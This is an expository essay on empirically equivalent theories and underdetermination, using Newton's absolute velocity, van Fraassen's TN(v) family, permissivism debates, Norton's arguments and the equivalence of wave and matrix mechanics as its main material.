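# Theories that agree on every observation: whether they are one theory, and whether choosing between them is arbitrary

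## What does it mean for two theories to agree on every observation?

In the philosophy of science, two theories are empirically equivalent when they have the same observable consequences. People could see and measure the same things whichever theory was true. The theories may still disagree about what exists. Physics and chemistry deal largely with things that nobody perceives directly, such as atoms, fields and forces, and two theories can predict the same meter readings from different unseen things.

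A theory's ontology is everything that has to exist for the theory to be true. If a theory says that heat is the motion of molecules, molecules are part of its ontology, while the height of the mercury in a thermometer is an observable consequence. The theory could be right about the mercury and wrong about the molecules. By the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's rough definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism*, a theory is empirically adequate if everything it implies about observable things and events is true, including events that nobody watched and events that have not happened yet. Two empirically equivalent theories are therefore either both empirically adequate or both inadequate, even if only one of them (or neither) is true.

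Pairs like this raise the worry of underdetermination, where the evidence does not settle which of several rival theories to believe. *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, opens with the example of someone who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The total rules out six oranges, but it fits both one orange with eight apples and two oranges with six apples. Looking in the bag would settle the question, but no observation can settle the choice between empirically equivalent theories.

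### A universe at rest and a universe adrift

The standard example comes from Isaac Newton, who held that space is distinct from the bodies in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Newton's Views on Space, Time, and Motion* explains that he called it absolute space to distinguish it from the relative spaces that people measure from the shore or the sun. A place in absolute space stays the same place over time, so a body either stays where it is or moves to another place. It therefore has an absolute velocity, which is its speed and direction through space itself. Newton's best-known evidence for absolute space was a spinning bucket, in which the water climbs the sides. He argued that only a fixed background space could explain the visible effects of rotation, but a body's absolute velocity has no such effects.

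The calculation is short. Take two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂, at positions x₁ and x₂ that change with time t. Newton's laws of motion and gravitation give the acceleration of the first body as

a₁ = G m₂ (x₂ − x₁) / |x₂ − x₁|³

where G is the gravitational constant. A matching equation holds for the second body. Positions enter only through the difference x₂ − x₁, which is to say through the distance and direction from one body to the other. Now add the same steady drift to both, so that x₁ becomes x₁ + ut and x₂ becomes x₂ + ut, where u is some constant velocity.

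On the right-hand side, (x₂ + ut) − (x₁ + ut) equals x₂ − x₁, so that side is unchanged. On the left, the first body's velocity goes from v₁ to v₁ + u. Acceleration is the rate at which velocity changes, and u is constant, so a₁ stays the same. So if the original motion obeys Newton's laws, the drifting motion does too. The same steps work for any number of bodies and for any force that depends only on the distances between them.

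If one stone sits at 0 metres while another starts at 10 metres and moves away at 1 metre per second, then after three seconds they are at 0 and 13 metres. (The gravity between two stones is far too weak to matter here.) If the whole universe also drifts at 5 metres per second in the same direction, they end up at 15 and 28 metres. The stones are 13 metres apart in both cases.

Physicists call this kind of change a boost. *Symmetries and the philosophy of language* (Dewar 2014) treats boosts as a symmetry of Newtonian gravitation, where a symmetry is a change in the description of the world that turns every situation the laws allow into another they allow. Other conceivable laws lack this symmetry. Suppose space resisted motion with a drag force of −kv on every body, whatever its mass. In a drifting universe, light bodies would lose their drift faster than heavy ones, and people inside could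 watch them separate. Newton's physics has no such drag, and in it a force is measured only by the acceleration it produces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Space and Time* traces the difficulty to this feature: the causal interactions among a set of bodies cannot depend on how fast the whole set is moving.

A universe at rest and a drifting universe look the same from inside, because people observe motion by observing where bodies are relative to other bodies, such as a planet against the stars or a pointer against a dial. The drift carries the pointer and the dial along together. Whether a cleverer instrument could detect the drift is a separate dispute. Galileo described passengers below decks who cannot tell a smoothly sailing ship from one at anchor. Those passengers can climb up and look at the shore, but there is nothing outside the universe against which to check its motion.

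The fifth corollary to the laws in Newton's *Principia* (1687) states that bodies in a given space move among themselves in the same way whether that space is at rest or moving uniformly in a straight line. Newton had already applied this to the planets in a manuscript of 1684, where he wrote that their relative motions are the same whether the whole space of the heavens rests, "as is commonly believed", or moves uniformly. Leibniz later used the idea of a moving universe to argue against absolute space.

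Van Fraassen turned the example into a family of theories in *The Scientific Image* (1980), in a passage that Acuña quotes in *Artificial Examples of Empirical Equivalence*. TN is Newton's mechanics and theory of gravitation, and TN(v) is TN plus the postulate that the centre of gravity of the solar system has the constant absolute velocity v. Newton chose TN(0). The family has one member for every speed in every direction, so it is infinite, and any two members contradict each other. For example, the solar system cannot be at absolute rest and also be moving at five kilometres per second towards the Pole Star. Yet by the calculation above, if TN(0) is empirically adequate, then so is every other TN(v).

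Someone who takes absolute space seriously must hold that exactly one value of v is correct, though no observation will reveal which. Van Fraassen's own position, constructive empiricism, is that science aims at empirically adequate theories and need not settle whether what they say about unobservable things is true. Many readers think he adopted it because of cases like this one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls that reading mistaken, because a theory can meet the aim he sets for science even if a rival meets it equally well.

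### Fitting the data so far, and matching in every prediction

Empirical equivalence is easily confused with a much weaker kind of agreement. The philosopher John Worrall calls two theories data equivalent when both fit the evidence collected so far, and he keeps "empirically equivalent" for theories that share all their observable consequences. Data equivalence is easy to achieve. Suppose that three measurements give the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). The line y = x passes through them, and so does the curve y = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3). At x = 4 the line gives 4 and the curve gives 10, so a fourth measurement will rule out at least one of them. Infinitely many other curves will still pass through all four points. But if measurements can in principle reach every value of x, no two different curves are empirically equivalent, because they differ at some value of x.

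In the early nineteenth century, some physicists held that light was a stream of particles and others that it was a wave in a medium. Both theories could explain why light bends on entering water, but the particle theory predicted that light travels faster in water than in air, while the wave theory predicted that it travels slower. Nobody could use this difference to choose between them until Léon Foucault built an apparatus to compare the speeds and found that light was slower in water. Even before then, the two theories were not empirically equivalent, because their predictions differed.

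A third grade of agreement lies between these two, in which theories match on everything that existing instruments can detect. Before anyone had built a neutrino detector, a theory that included neutrinos would have agreed in this way with one that left them out but made the same predictions for existing equipment. Frost-Arnold and Magnus (2010), in *The Identical Rivals Response to Underdetermination*, point out that it would have been rash to drop neutrinos on those grounds, because physicists had good reason to expect that better technology would find them. Absolute velocity is different because it isn't hidden by being small or faint, so more sensitive instruments would not help to detect it.

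In a 1991 article, Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin doubted that anyone can draw this last line with confidence. What counts as observable changes as instruments improve. A theory also yields predictions only together with auxiliary assumptions, such as how a telescope works, and those change too. Laudan and Leplin concluded that any judgment that two theories are empirically equivalent is relative to the state of science at the time and may later stop holding. Newton's case shows how that could happen. In the mid-nineteenth century, many physicists believed that light travels through an ether, and they could reasonably hope to measure the earth's absolute velocity against it. Anyone who adds to TN(v) an ether at rest in absolute space should expect different optical results for different values of v.

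One usual reply is to compare larger packages, in which each theory comes with all the assumptions it needs for its predictions. The other is to accept that two theories may stop being equivalent, but argue that belief in a theory is hard to justify if the theory always has some equivalent rival, even if the rival keeps changing. The first reply works well for van Fraassen's family. If forces that depend only on distances govern everything, including measuring instruments, then the equivalence of TN(0) and TN(v) follows from the laws and does not depend on a guess about future technology. Laudan and Leplin's point is still an objection to assuming that the actual world is like that.

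### A different problem: what to blame when a prediction fails

Auxiliary assumptions lead to another problem that is also called underdetermination. The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that experimenters never test a hypothesis alone. When a prediction fails, they learn that at least one of the assumptions behind it is wrong, but not which one. Duhem applied this even to Foucault's result. He thought it refuted the particle theorists' system as a whole, but left open whether the mistake was the particles or some other assumption about how water acts on them. W. V. O. Quine later extended the point from physics to all human knowledge.

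It can be hard to tell whether a prediction failed because the theory is wrong or because another assumption is. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. They tried the same remedy for a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit and postulated a planet called Vulcan, which does not exist. In this case Newton's theory was wrong, and Einstein's general relativity later explained the discrepancy.

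In these cases a prediction has failed, and the question is which assumption to revise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this holist underdetermination, and distinguishes it from contrastive underdetermination, in which a body of evidence supports more than one theory. TN(0) has no failed prediction to explain. Solving Duhem's problem would tell us which assumption to blame when a prediction fails, but it would not help us choose between TN(0) and TN(v), or between any other theories that agree on every observation.

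### Four responses

Empirical equivalence is a relation between theories' predictions, whereas underdetermination concerns what people have reason to believe. Neither implies the other. There may be good reasons to prefer one of two empirically equivalent theories that have nothing to do with its predictions, and the rival theories of light show that underdetermination can occur without empirical equivalence. Frost-Arnold and Magnus sort the possible reactions to an apparent case of underdetermination by whether the evidence and the standards of good reasoning really fail to settle the matter, and whether one goes on to choose a theory.

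| Response | Is the choice really underdetermined? | Does one choose? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agnostic | Yes | No | A passenger below decks thinks that the ship is either moving or at rest, and admits to not knowing which. |
| Fideist | Yes | Yes | A believer in TN(0) grants that nothing favours it over TN(v) and believes it anyway. |
| Gnostic | No | Yes | A physicist prefers standard particle physics to the same physics plus an undetectable dragon in a garage, because it is simpler. |
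| Identical rivals | No | No | A reader discovers that two "rival" theories are one biochemistry textbook in French and in German. |

Agnostics and defenders of the identical rivals response both decline to choose, but for different reasons. An agnostic about absolute velocity thinks that v has a true value that people will never know, whereas defenders of the identical rivals response think that it has no true value. Defenders of the gnostic response usually add to the standards by which scientists compare theories. Scientific realists, who hold that successful theories give us reason to believe in the unobservable things they posit, often add simplicity, explanatory power or the successful prediction of something new. It is not obvious how any of these would pick out a value of v. Zero is perhaps a simpler value than five kilometres per second, but that is a weak reason to think that the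 solar system is at rest.

The textbook example makes the identical rivals response look easier than it usually is. Both editions posit the same amino acids and enzymes, so a reader can accept everything in both. TN(0) and TN(v), as they stand, contradict each other. To treat them as one theory, a physicist has to stop counting absolute velocity among the things that exist. Frost-Arnold and Magnus argue that, outside trivial cases such as translations and changes of units, calling two rivals identical means removing something from the ontology of at least one of them. If there is no absolute velocity, no theory in van Fraassen's family is true as he wrote it, including Newton's own version.

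## Why would choosing between such theories be arbitrary?

Newton held that the centre of gravity of the solar system was at rest. If someone had asked him why he preferred this to a drift of five kilometres per second towards the Pole Star, he could not have pointed to an observation, because his own fifth corollary leaves no observable difference between the two. If the arbitrariness argument is sound, he had nothing else to point to either. It has four steps:

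1. Two theories contradict each other, but they have all the same observable consequences.
2. Nothing except their observable consequences bears on which of them is true.
3. So the evidence favours neither theory over the other.
4. So anyone who chooses one of them does so without a reason.

Defenders of the identical rivals response reject step 1 because they deny there are two theories to choose between. Laudan and Leplin doubt step 1 because new instruments may separate theories that once seemed equivalent. Scientific realists usually reject step 2 and hold that simplicity or explanatory power also gives us reason to think a theory is true. Some epistemologists accept that the evidence can support both theories equally but deny that step 4 follows, because they think the same evidence can permit a person to believe either of two incompatible claims.

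In *An analysis of empirical equivalence, its foundation, the evidence-theory distinction*, Koolage argues that a reasoned choice can't be defended by appeal to the non-empirical virtues of theories, the evidence itself, or the past success of science. Koolage adds that this defence of the arbitrariness argument works only against people who are undecided about scientific realism and against realists who don't rest their case on the theoretical virtues. Someone who already takes simplicity as a sign of truth will reject step 2.

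Without step 2, step 3 does not follow. Laudan, in *Demystifying Underdetermination*, points out that two theories can entail the same evidence without being equally worthy of belief. One of his illustrations uses Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. If a theory T entails a piece of evidence e, its probability after e turns up is

P(T | e) = P(T) / P(e)

where P(T) is the theory's earlier probability and P(e) is how probable e was. Suppose that theory A starts at 0.3, theory B starts at 0.1, and P(e) is 0.5. Afterwards A stands at 0.6 and B at 0.2. The evidence has doubled both probabilities, and A is still three times as probable as B. But that is because A started ahead. No observation that both theories entail can change the ratio between them, so a person who ends up preferring A preferred it from the start, and still owes a reason for that.

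Philosophers also disagree about what counts as evidence. Timothy Williamson identifies a person's evidence with everything they know, and *Underdetermination and evidence* (2007) argues that anyone who accepts this will find the underdetermination argument question-begging. If a physicist knows that there are electrons, then their existence is part of her evidence, and it counts against a rival theory that has no electrons but predicts the same meter readings. Anyone who insists that her evidence consists only of observations is assuming that she knows nothing about unobservable things. The objection is much weaker in Newton's case, since hardly anyone would say that he knew the solar system to be at rest.

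### What people conclude from it

If the argument succeeds, Koolage sees it as a motive for selecting no theory, which is the agnostic's position. Others call the choice a convention, as Henri Poincaré did for the geometry of space. The choice is then like that of which side of the road to drive on, where drivers have to keep to one side even though neither is the true one.

People can still have practical reasons for adopting a convention. Setting v to zero saves a physicist from carrying an extra term through every calculation. Quine thought that people revise their beliefs to favor simplicity, familiarity, scope and fruitfulness, and try to disturb as few central beliefs as they can. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he explicitly regarded such virtues as pragmatic. These virtues may explain why people use TN(0), but if they are only pragmatic, they are not a reason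 to believe that the solar system is at rest.

The philosopher Mary Hesse argued that if logic and observation leave a choice open, scientists must be using further criteria, and that these differ between groups and periods. She thought it "only a short step" to say that social factors explain why scientists adopt the criteria they do. David Bloor, a sociologist of science, went further. He observed that scientists sometimes change theories without new evidence and sometimes keep them despite new evidence against them, and concluded that "the stability of a system of belief is the prerogative of its users".

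Laudan replies that Bloor's conclusion does not follow. Surgery is not always necessary to cure gallstones, and it does not always work, but it may still be the right treatment for a particular patient. He also objects that Hesse treats everything beyond deductive logic as social and confuses reasons with causes. Knowing that no argument favours either of two theories does not explain how a physicist came to believe one of them. Laudan also describes a case in which scientists accepted evidence against the side they favoured. In the eighteenth century the Paris Académie des Sciences sent expeditions to Peru and Lapland to find out whether the earth bulges at the equator, as Newton's theory predicted and Descartes's did not. Although the scientists who assembled the results generally favoured the Cartesian side, they reported that the earth bulges.

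Those two theories predicted different shapes, though, which could be measured. No expedition could have decided between TN(0) and TN(v), so there are fewer alternatives to a social explanation here. Perhaps Newton settled on zero because of custom. But custom would explain his choice without justifying it, so the choice would be no less arbitrary.

### Einstein's remark about arbitrary choice

Einstein suggested that the arbitrariness counts against the theories themselves. In his *Autobiographical Notes* he distinguished between criticising a theory's "external confirmation", or agreement with the facts, and criticising its "inner perfection", which has to do with how natural and logically simple its premises are. In discussing inner perfection, he wrote that a theory deserves more esteem when accepting it does not require an "arbitrary choice among theories that are equivalent and possess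 analogous structures".

The physicist Spekkens (2019), in *The ontological identity of empirical indiscernibles*, reads this sentence as a statement of Leibniz's principle, the rule that physicists should replace a theory if it posits distinct situations that, according to the theory itself, no observation could tell apart. He takes "equivalent" to mean empirically equivalent. It cannot mean identical, because then there would be nothing to choose between, and it has to imply that the theories make the same predictions, since otherwise experiment could decide between them and the remark would belong under external confirmation. Such theories have the same observable structure, not merely an analogous one, so he concludes that the "analogous structures" must be unobservable and that the theories must differ in their ontologies.

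On this reading, van Fraassen's family is a clear example, because anyone who adopts TN(0) has picked it from an infinite list of theories that differ only in absolute velocity. A theory with no absolute velocity is not on any such list, and by Einstein's standard that makes it better.

The weak point is the inference from the remark's place in the *Notes*. Also under inner perfection, Einstein says that of two theories with equally simple foundations, the one that makes more specific claims is better. Such theories need not make the same predictions, so a remark under that heading can apply to theories that experiment could separate. Einstein may instead have meant that a theory is better if it leaves fewer numbers for experiment to supply, which would fit his statement that he was speaking "from the logical standpoint". For example, Newton's law of gravitation has the same form whatever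 the value of G. Each value gives a different possible theory, all of them equally good logically, and only measurement picks one out.

Spekkens admits that Einstein did not call the equivalence empirical or the structures ontological, and that he could have stated Leibniz's principle better if that was what he intended. Einstein acknowledged a lack of precision and was not sure that he could ever do better. The strongest support for Spekkens comes later in the *Notes*, where Einstein criticises classical mechanics from this second point of view. Classical mechanics favours inertial frames, the frames of reference in which a body free of forces keeps a constant velocity. Spekkens argues that this preference is arbitrary in the relevant sense, because an accelerated frame has the same observable effects as a suitable gravitational field.

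Julian Barbour, a physicist whom Spekkens quotes, thinks the principle of sufficient reason drove Einstein towards general relativity. This is Leibniz's doctrine that there is always a reason why things are as they are and not otherwise. If the universe had an absolute velocity, there would have to be a reason for that velocity rather than another, but it is hard to imagine one, since bodies would move relative to each other in the same way at any velocity. Leibniz complained that such a motion would be "without design". According to Barbour, Einstein had the same complaint about Newton's absolute space, which singles out certain frames of reference when nobody could find a reason why they should be special.

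A reason why something is so is different from a reason to believe it. A coin under a cup landed heads because of how someone threw it, but a person who hasn't looked has no reason to believe heads over tails. A uranium atom may decay at noon for no reason, and a detector can still provide excellent reason to believe that it did. The arbitrariness argument is about reasons for belief, so someone who rejects the principle of sufficient reason can accept all four steps and conclude only that absolute velocity is a brute fact that nobody knows.

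Spekkens connects the two by reading Leibniz's doctrine as a claim that a good explanation has no arbitrary elements, meaning elements that are one way and not another for no reason anyone can give. He also thinks Barbour leaves out observation. Einstein could not have concluded from a dislike of arbitrary elements alone that the same laws hold in an accelerated frame as in an inertial frame with a gravitational field. He needed the observed fact that experiments come out the same in both.

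Don Howard, a historian and philosopher of science, identifies a different principle, *Eindeutigkeit* (German for "unambiguousness"), which he thinks Einstein took from Joseph Petzoldt. In Petzoldt's example, a ball at rest on a flat, frictionless surface is struck straight on by another ball. It must move off along the line of the blow, because a path ten degrees to one side would be no better justified than a path ten degrees to the other, and only the straight path has no such counterpart. Spekkens grants that this resembles the principle of sufficient reason but denies that it is Leibniz's principle, because the ball's direction can be observed. Petzoldt is choosing between different predictions, not between theories that make the same predictions.

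Petzoldt's reasoning seems to favour Newton's choice of rest only if we consider reflections and rotations alone. These leave rest unchanged, and rest is the only state without an equal and opposite counterpart. A drift towards the Pole Star, for example, has one in an equal drift away from it. But boosts are as much a symmetry of Newton's laws as reflections are, and they can turn rest into any other steady motion, so under boosts zero is one velocity among infinitely many.

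It is not clear how far Spekkens wants to take the principle. In one place he says that it rules out only a particular kind of underdetermination, in which some element within a theory, such as absolute velocity, can vary without any observable effect. Two theories with quite different structures could then match in every prediction without the principle counting against either. Elsewhere he writes that a theory is viable only if it has no empirically equivalent rival with a different ontology. That is much stronger, and no theory would be viable if every theory had such a rival, even a contrived one that adds an undetectable object.

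### Believing one of them anyway

Someone might accept steps 1 to 3 and go on believing TN(0), because they think a tie leaves people free to believe either theory. Epistemologists disagree about whether this could be rational. Permissivists hold that one body of evidence sometimes allows more than one rational attitude to the same claim. Their opponents hold that it never does, a view known as Uniqueness. Permissivists often cite palaeontologists who study the same evidence and disagree about what killed the dinosaurs, since it seems harsh to call all but one party irrational.

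In 2005 the philosopher Roger White objected that permissivism makes belief arbitrary. Suppose the evidence permits believing some claim and also permits believing its opposite. A person could form a belief by studying the evidence, or by taking one of two pills at random, each of which produces one of the two beliefs. Taking a pill is obviously a bad way to form a belief. But White asked why studying the evidence is any better if both beliefs are rational. With either method, the person ends up with a rational belief, and something unconnected with the truth determines which one.

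Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, answers that people form beliefs by their own epistemic standards, which are ways of getting from evidence to belief that they trust to lead to the truth. More than one set of standards can be rational. Her example is Sally, an atheist who thinks that theists can be rational too. Sally does not regard her atheism as arbitrary, because by her standards the evidence supports it. She would refuse White's pill, since it would either give her a belief that conflicts with her standards or replace those standards with ones she now trusts less. She can't justify trusting her own standards without relying on them, but Schoenfield replies that defenders of Uniqueness are in the same position.

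Simpson (2017), in *Permissivism and the Arbitrariness Objection*, thinks this only moves the arbitrariness from beliefs to standards. If Sally considers her standards more accurate than a theist's, she has found a fault in the theist's standards, and it is odd for her to call the two equally rational. In Simpson's example, Sally is 60% confident of something but thinks 20% would be just as rational, and someone offers her a bet that costs $1 and returns $2 if she is right. At 60% she can expect to gain 20 cents, and at 20% to lose 60 cents. It is hard to see how she could decide whether to bet while treating both figures as equally rational.

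Simpson's own solution depends on people's abilities. Two detectives study the same evidence, and each is 70% confident that a different suspect did it. One is good at spotting insincere witnesses, while the other is poor at that but good at seeing how a lot of evidence fits together. Each uses the method that suits her and has a long record of success with it. Neither method is better in itself, but each detective has a reason to use her own. Simpson concedes that if they learned their records were equally good, they might have to move towards each other's opinions.

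Schoenfield's and Simpson's replies cover cases in which the evidence leaves a question open and something else about the believer settles it. They therefore help a believer in TN(0) who knows that the evidence is exactly tied only if she has something else to go on. *Permissivism, Underdetermination, and Evidence*, by Jackson and LaFore, distinguishes cases in which the evidence alone fails to determine what a person should believe from cases in which everything relevant fails to determine it, including the person's standards and background assumptions. The believer in TN(0) may think that zero is the simplest speed and that simplicity is a sign of truth. Then she can use Schoenfield's reply, but she has rejected step 2 of the arbitrariness argument, not the inference to step 4. If her standards give no weight to anything of that sort, the theories are tied by her standards too, and she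 cannot appeal to her standards to justify believing one of them.

Simpson's reply is even less use to her. The detectives can have a record of success because people sometimes find out who committed a crime, but nobody has ever found out anything's absolute velocity. A physicist could point to a good record with simple theories in cases that experiment later settled, but anyone who accepts step 2 will doubt that the record carries over to a case that no experiment can settle. The bet does not carry over either, because nobody could ever find out who won.

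Ye (2019) describes the arbitrariness objection as a worry about learning that one is in a permissive case. A person who accepts step 2 can learn from a few lines of algebra that the evidence is tied between TN(0) and TN(v), which undercuts any hope a permissivist might have that people seldom learn this. It is then hard for her to believe either theory, because if two incompatible theories are equally probable by her standards, neither can be more than 50% probable. With a thousand equally probable velocities, none can be more than 0.1% probable, and van Fraassen's family has infinitely many.

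Jackson (2026) defends the most permissive of these views in *The Case for Epistemic Options*, a draft chapter of a planned book. She argues that one person at one time can sometimes rationally believe a claim, disbelieve it or suspend judgment, partly because several explanations of the evidence can be equally good. She leaves the arbitrariness objection to the next chapter. In one of her examples, a juror has a shaky eyewitness, ambiguous DNA and a second suspect with a motive, and can build a good case for guilt or for innocence. The juror has options because such different kinds of evidence are hard to weigh against each other. In another, an investor can't tell whether a start-up will succeed. Jackson thinks that even after the company wins a major contract, the investor may either believe it will succeed or suspend judgment. Newton's case is different, because with TN(0) and TN(v) there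 is nothing to weigh on either side, and any reason to prefer zero, however slight, would break the tie.

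## Are there serious examples, or only contrived ones?

The arbitrariness argument applies only to theories that have empirically equivalent rivals. Newton's theory has infinitely many. If every theory has at least one, the argument threatens all beliefs about unobservable things, but if hardly any other theory does, a chemist can go on believing in molecules without answering it.

### Recipes that work on any theory

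The philosopher André Kukla argued in *Does every theory have empirically equivalent rivals?* (1996) that rivals are easy to make, and gave recipes for turning any theory T into one. One such rival is that all of T's observable consequences are true but T itself is false. Another is that the world obeys T whenever someone is observing it and obeys some incompatible theory the rest of the time. A third is that powerful beings manipulate people's experiences so that T appears to be true.

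Strictly, only T′ is empirically equivalent to T. A theory's observable consequences include events that nobody watches. If the second rival is true, a candle in an empty room might burn without getting shorter, and if the third is true, there might be no candles at all. Nobody could ever distinguish these rivals from T by observation, but they match T only in what people experience.

Kyle Stanford, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on underdetermination, objects that such recipes merely restate Descartes's doubt about an evil demon. Anyone who takes them seriously has just as much reason to doubt everyday beliefs, so they raise no special problem for theories about atoms or fields. In the article's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, he gives a similar answer to the old suggestion that the universe is constantly shrinking while the constants of physics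 change so that no one can detect it.

This works less well against T′. If T is the claim that there is a table in the next room, it has no content beyond what people can observe, so T′ is a contradiction. T′ is therefore a consistent rival only to theories about unobservable things, and someone can accept it while believing in tables.

Norton (2003), in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, gives a better reply to T′, that it involves "gratuitous impoverishment". Anyone who proposes T′ uses the unobservable parts of T to work out its predictions, and then denies that those parts exist. Norton's example is the theory that the world began in 4004 BC, complete with fossils. To say which fossils lie in which rocks, its defenders have to work out what an ancient earth would have left behind, and then deny that the earth is ancient. Nothing in the rocks favours 4004 BC over 8008 BC or last Tuesday,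 so the date is like v in van Fraassen's family of theories, where every value fits the observations.

Norton adds that the fossil record counts strongly against a creation in 4004 BC. But if a theory is supported by everything it entails, the fossils support a recent creation and an old earth equally. Norton rejects that rule as too permissive, because a theory combined with any irrelevant claim still entails everything the theory does, so the combination would be as well supported as the theory alone. He admits, however, that observations that two theories both entail cannot change their relative probabilities. Anyone who thinks that only observable consequences bear on truth can therefore reject his conclusion, but must then hold that geologists have no evidence that the earth is old.

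The charge of impoverishment also depends on what T is. If T is TN(0), then T′ is true if Newton's laws hold and the solar system is moving at five kilometres per second, or at any other nonzero speed. T′ is then much easier to believe than T, which allows only one of infinitely many velocities. (Norton discusses a stronger version of T′, in which all of T's theoretical claims are false.) No prediction depends on v being zero, so denying it removes nothing needed for prediction. The predictions about fossils, however, do depend on an ancient earth, if only as an assumption used in the calculations.

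### New instruments and new assumptions

Less contrived pairs still face Laudan and Leplin's objection that new instruments or new auxiliary assumptions may separate theories that now agree.

Norton (2019), in *The Uniqueness of Domain-Specific Inductive Logics*, describes a pair that turned out to be distinguishable in this way. In the early seventeenth century, astronomers could choose between Copernicus's system, in which the sun is at rest, and Tycho Brahe's, in which the earth is at rest, the sun circles the earth, and the planets circle the sun. If Copernicus's system has the sun at 0, the earth at e(t) and Venus at p(t), then subtracting e(t) from every position gives Tycho's system, with the earth at 0, the sun at −e(t) and Venus at p(t) − e(t). The displacement from the sun to Venus is still p(t), and every other relative position is unchanged too, so no observation of the bodies'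 relative positions could favour either system.

Newton's physics settled whether the sun circles the earth or the earth circles the sun. For the sun to circle the earth, the earth would have to be much more massive than the sun, and its gravity would then pull Venus away from the sun. But Venus never appears more than about 47 degrees from the sun.

The same physics cannot separate TN(0) from TN(v), because they differ only by a constant velocity, and subtracting a constant velocity leaves every body's acceleration unchanged. Subtracting the earth's motion does change accelerations, because the earth's velocity keeps changing direction. To separate TN(0) from TN(v), Laudan and Leplin would need something beyond these laws. Frost-Arnold and Magnus report that Laudan and Leplin, in answer to van Fraassen, imagine discoveries that amount to an "übergyroscope", an instrument for detecting absolute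 motion. If TN covers only gravity, some further force may depend on absolute velocity and make such an instrument possible. But if TN is supposed to cover every force, the instrument would show that TN(0) and TN(v) are both false, though it might favour one of their successors.

In *Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination* (1991), Laudan and Leplin say that any claim to have found empirically equivalent theories is "defeasible", meaning that later findings may overturn it. They do not deny that such theories exist. Carl Hoefer and Alex Rosenberg replied in 1994 that the real problem concerns systems of the world, theories that account for every past, present and future observation. Nobody could break a tie between two such systems by adding an assumption, because they already include every assumption.

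Acuña grants this, but points out that nobody could know that a theory was a system of the world, because they would have to know that it would never fail and that no new kind of phenomenon would ever turn up. He compares the worry to Descartes's demon. His point shows that people could never recognise such a tie, but it doesn't show that there isn't one. Still, it is hard to see why a physicist should give up a particular theory because of a rival that nobody can name. Philip Kitcher similarly wants critics to produce the rival first, so that scientists can judge whether it is serious.

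### A few cases from physics

John Earman, a philosopher of physics, has given two serious examples. One is a version of Newtonian gravity in which curved spacetime replaces the gravitational field. The other concerns the shape of the universe. Space might close up on itself like the surface of a cylinder, so that a traveller who kept going straight would eventually return to the start, or it might never close. If space expands fast enough, light never gets all the way round, and even an observer who lived forever could not find out which is true. Einstein's general theory of relativity allows pairs of universes that differ in ways like this but look the same to observers inside them. John Manchak has argued that the problem remains even if we may assume that the laws we find locally hold everywhere.

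Norton replies that observers are in this position only individually. The observations of all observers together would determine the shape of the universe, but no one could collect them in one place. In Newton's case, even a complete record of everything observable would not determine v. So Earman's two universes may not be empirically equivalent by a strict definition, although an astronomer working from one planet still could not tell them apart.

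Earman thinks a few concrete examples are enough to raise the worry that "only a lack of imagination on our part" keeps scientists from seeing others everywhere. Most philosophers of science disagree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they note that the convincing examples all come from highly mathematical theories, where it is unclear what counts as a serious alternative. A handful of such cases is weak evidence that similar examples exist in geology or medicine.

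### Norton's argument from short proofs

Norton suspects that even the respectable examples are not really pairs. His argument has six steps:

1. To prove that two theories have the same observable consequences, someone needs a manageable description of those consequences.
2. For the first theory, the description will most likely have to use the theory's central unobservable things. If it could do without them, the theory would hardly need them.
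3. The same goes for the second theory.
4. The proof must therefore connect the unobservable parts of one theory with those of the other, which is unlikely to be manageable unless they are very similar.
5. Either each theory converts into the other without loss, or one of them contains something extra. The other theory yields the same observations without the extra part, which is therefore a strong candidate for surplus structure that represents nothing physical.
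6. So the two theories are strong candidates for being one theory in two formulations.

Newton's case fits this well. The proof that TN(0) and TN(v) agree takes only a few lines because it consists of a rule that turns one into the other by adding ut to every position. The rule changes only which bodies are at absolute rest, and by step 5 absolute rest is probably surplus.

Norton aims the argument at people who infer from a few equivalent pairs that every theory has such a rival. If each pair may be a single theory, that inference has no secure examples to start from. But he doesn't show that all empirically equivalent theories are the same. Two theories with entirely different unobservable parts might agree on every observation, and by his own reasoning nobody would be likely to prove it in a journal article. The pairs philosophers display would therefore look like reformulations whether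 or not there were others.

Kukla's T′ is a test for step 5. Its equivalence to T takes one line to prove, and T′ contains none of the unobservable things in T. A careless reading of step 5 would therefore make all of T's unobservable things surplus, including molecules. Norton avoids this because something is surplus only if the predictions of both theories can be derived without it, and the predictions of T′ have to be derived from T.

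Inferring that something does not exist because the predictions do not depend on it requires a further premise. Norton grants that anyone can insist the difference is physical, as Hendrik Lorentz did about the ether. In the later work, Norton argues that a factual difference between theories must either show up in some possible observation or lie outside empirical science. Investigators should then expect either to find evidence that separates the two theories or to discover that they never differed. But a believer in absolute space thinks there are facts no observation could reveal, so the premise assumes what is in dispute. Norton allows a possible exception for the past, since an archaeological site may no longer contain the evidence that would answer a question about it.

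To treat two theories as one, a physicist needs a version that keeps what they share and drops the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there is no general guarantee that such a version exists.

### Wave mechanics and matrix mechanics

Norton's example of theories that convert into each other without loss comes from quantum mechanics. In the mid-1920s physicists had two versions, the matrix mechanics of Werner Heisenberg and his colleagues and the wave mechanics of Erwin Schrödinger. In both, a prediction requires a state, which describes the system, and an operator, which stands for the quantity to be measured. In wave mechanics the state changes with time and the operator stays the same, while in matrix mechanics it is the other way round.

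In modern notation, let ψ be the state at the start, A the operator, and U the operation that carries a state forward to time t. The average result of measuring the quantity at time t is

⟨Uψ, A(Uψ)⟩ = ⟨ψ, (U†AU)ψ⟩

where the angle brackets stand for a product that gives a number, and U† is the operation that undoes U. On the left, U acts on the state, as in wave mechanics. On the right, it has become part of the operator, as in matrix mechanics. The number is the same. In much the same way, turning a pointer 30 degrees clockwise over a fixed dial gives the same reading as turning the dial 30 degrees anticlockwise under a fixed pointer.

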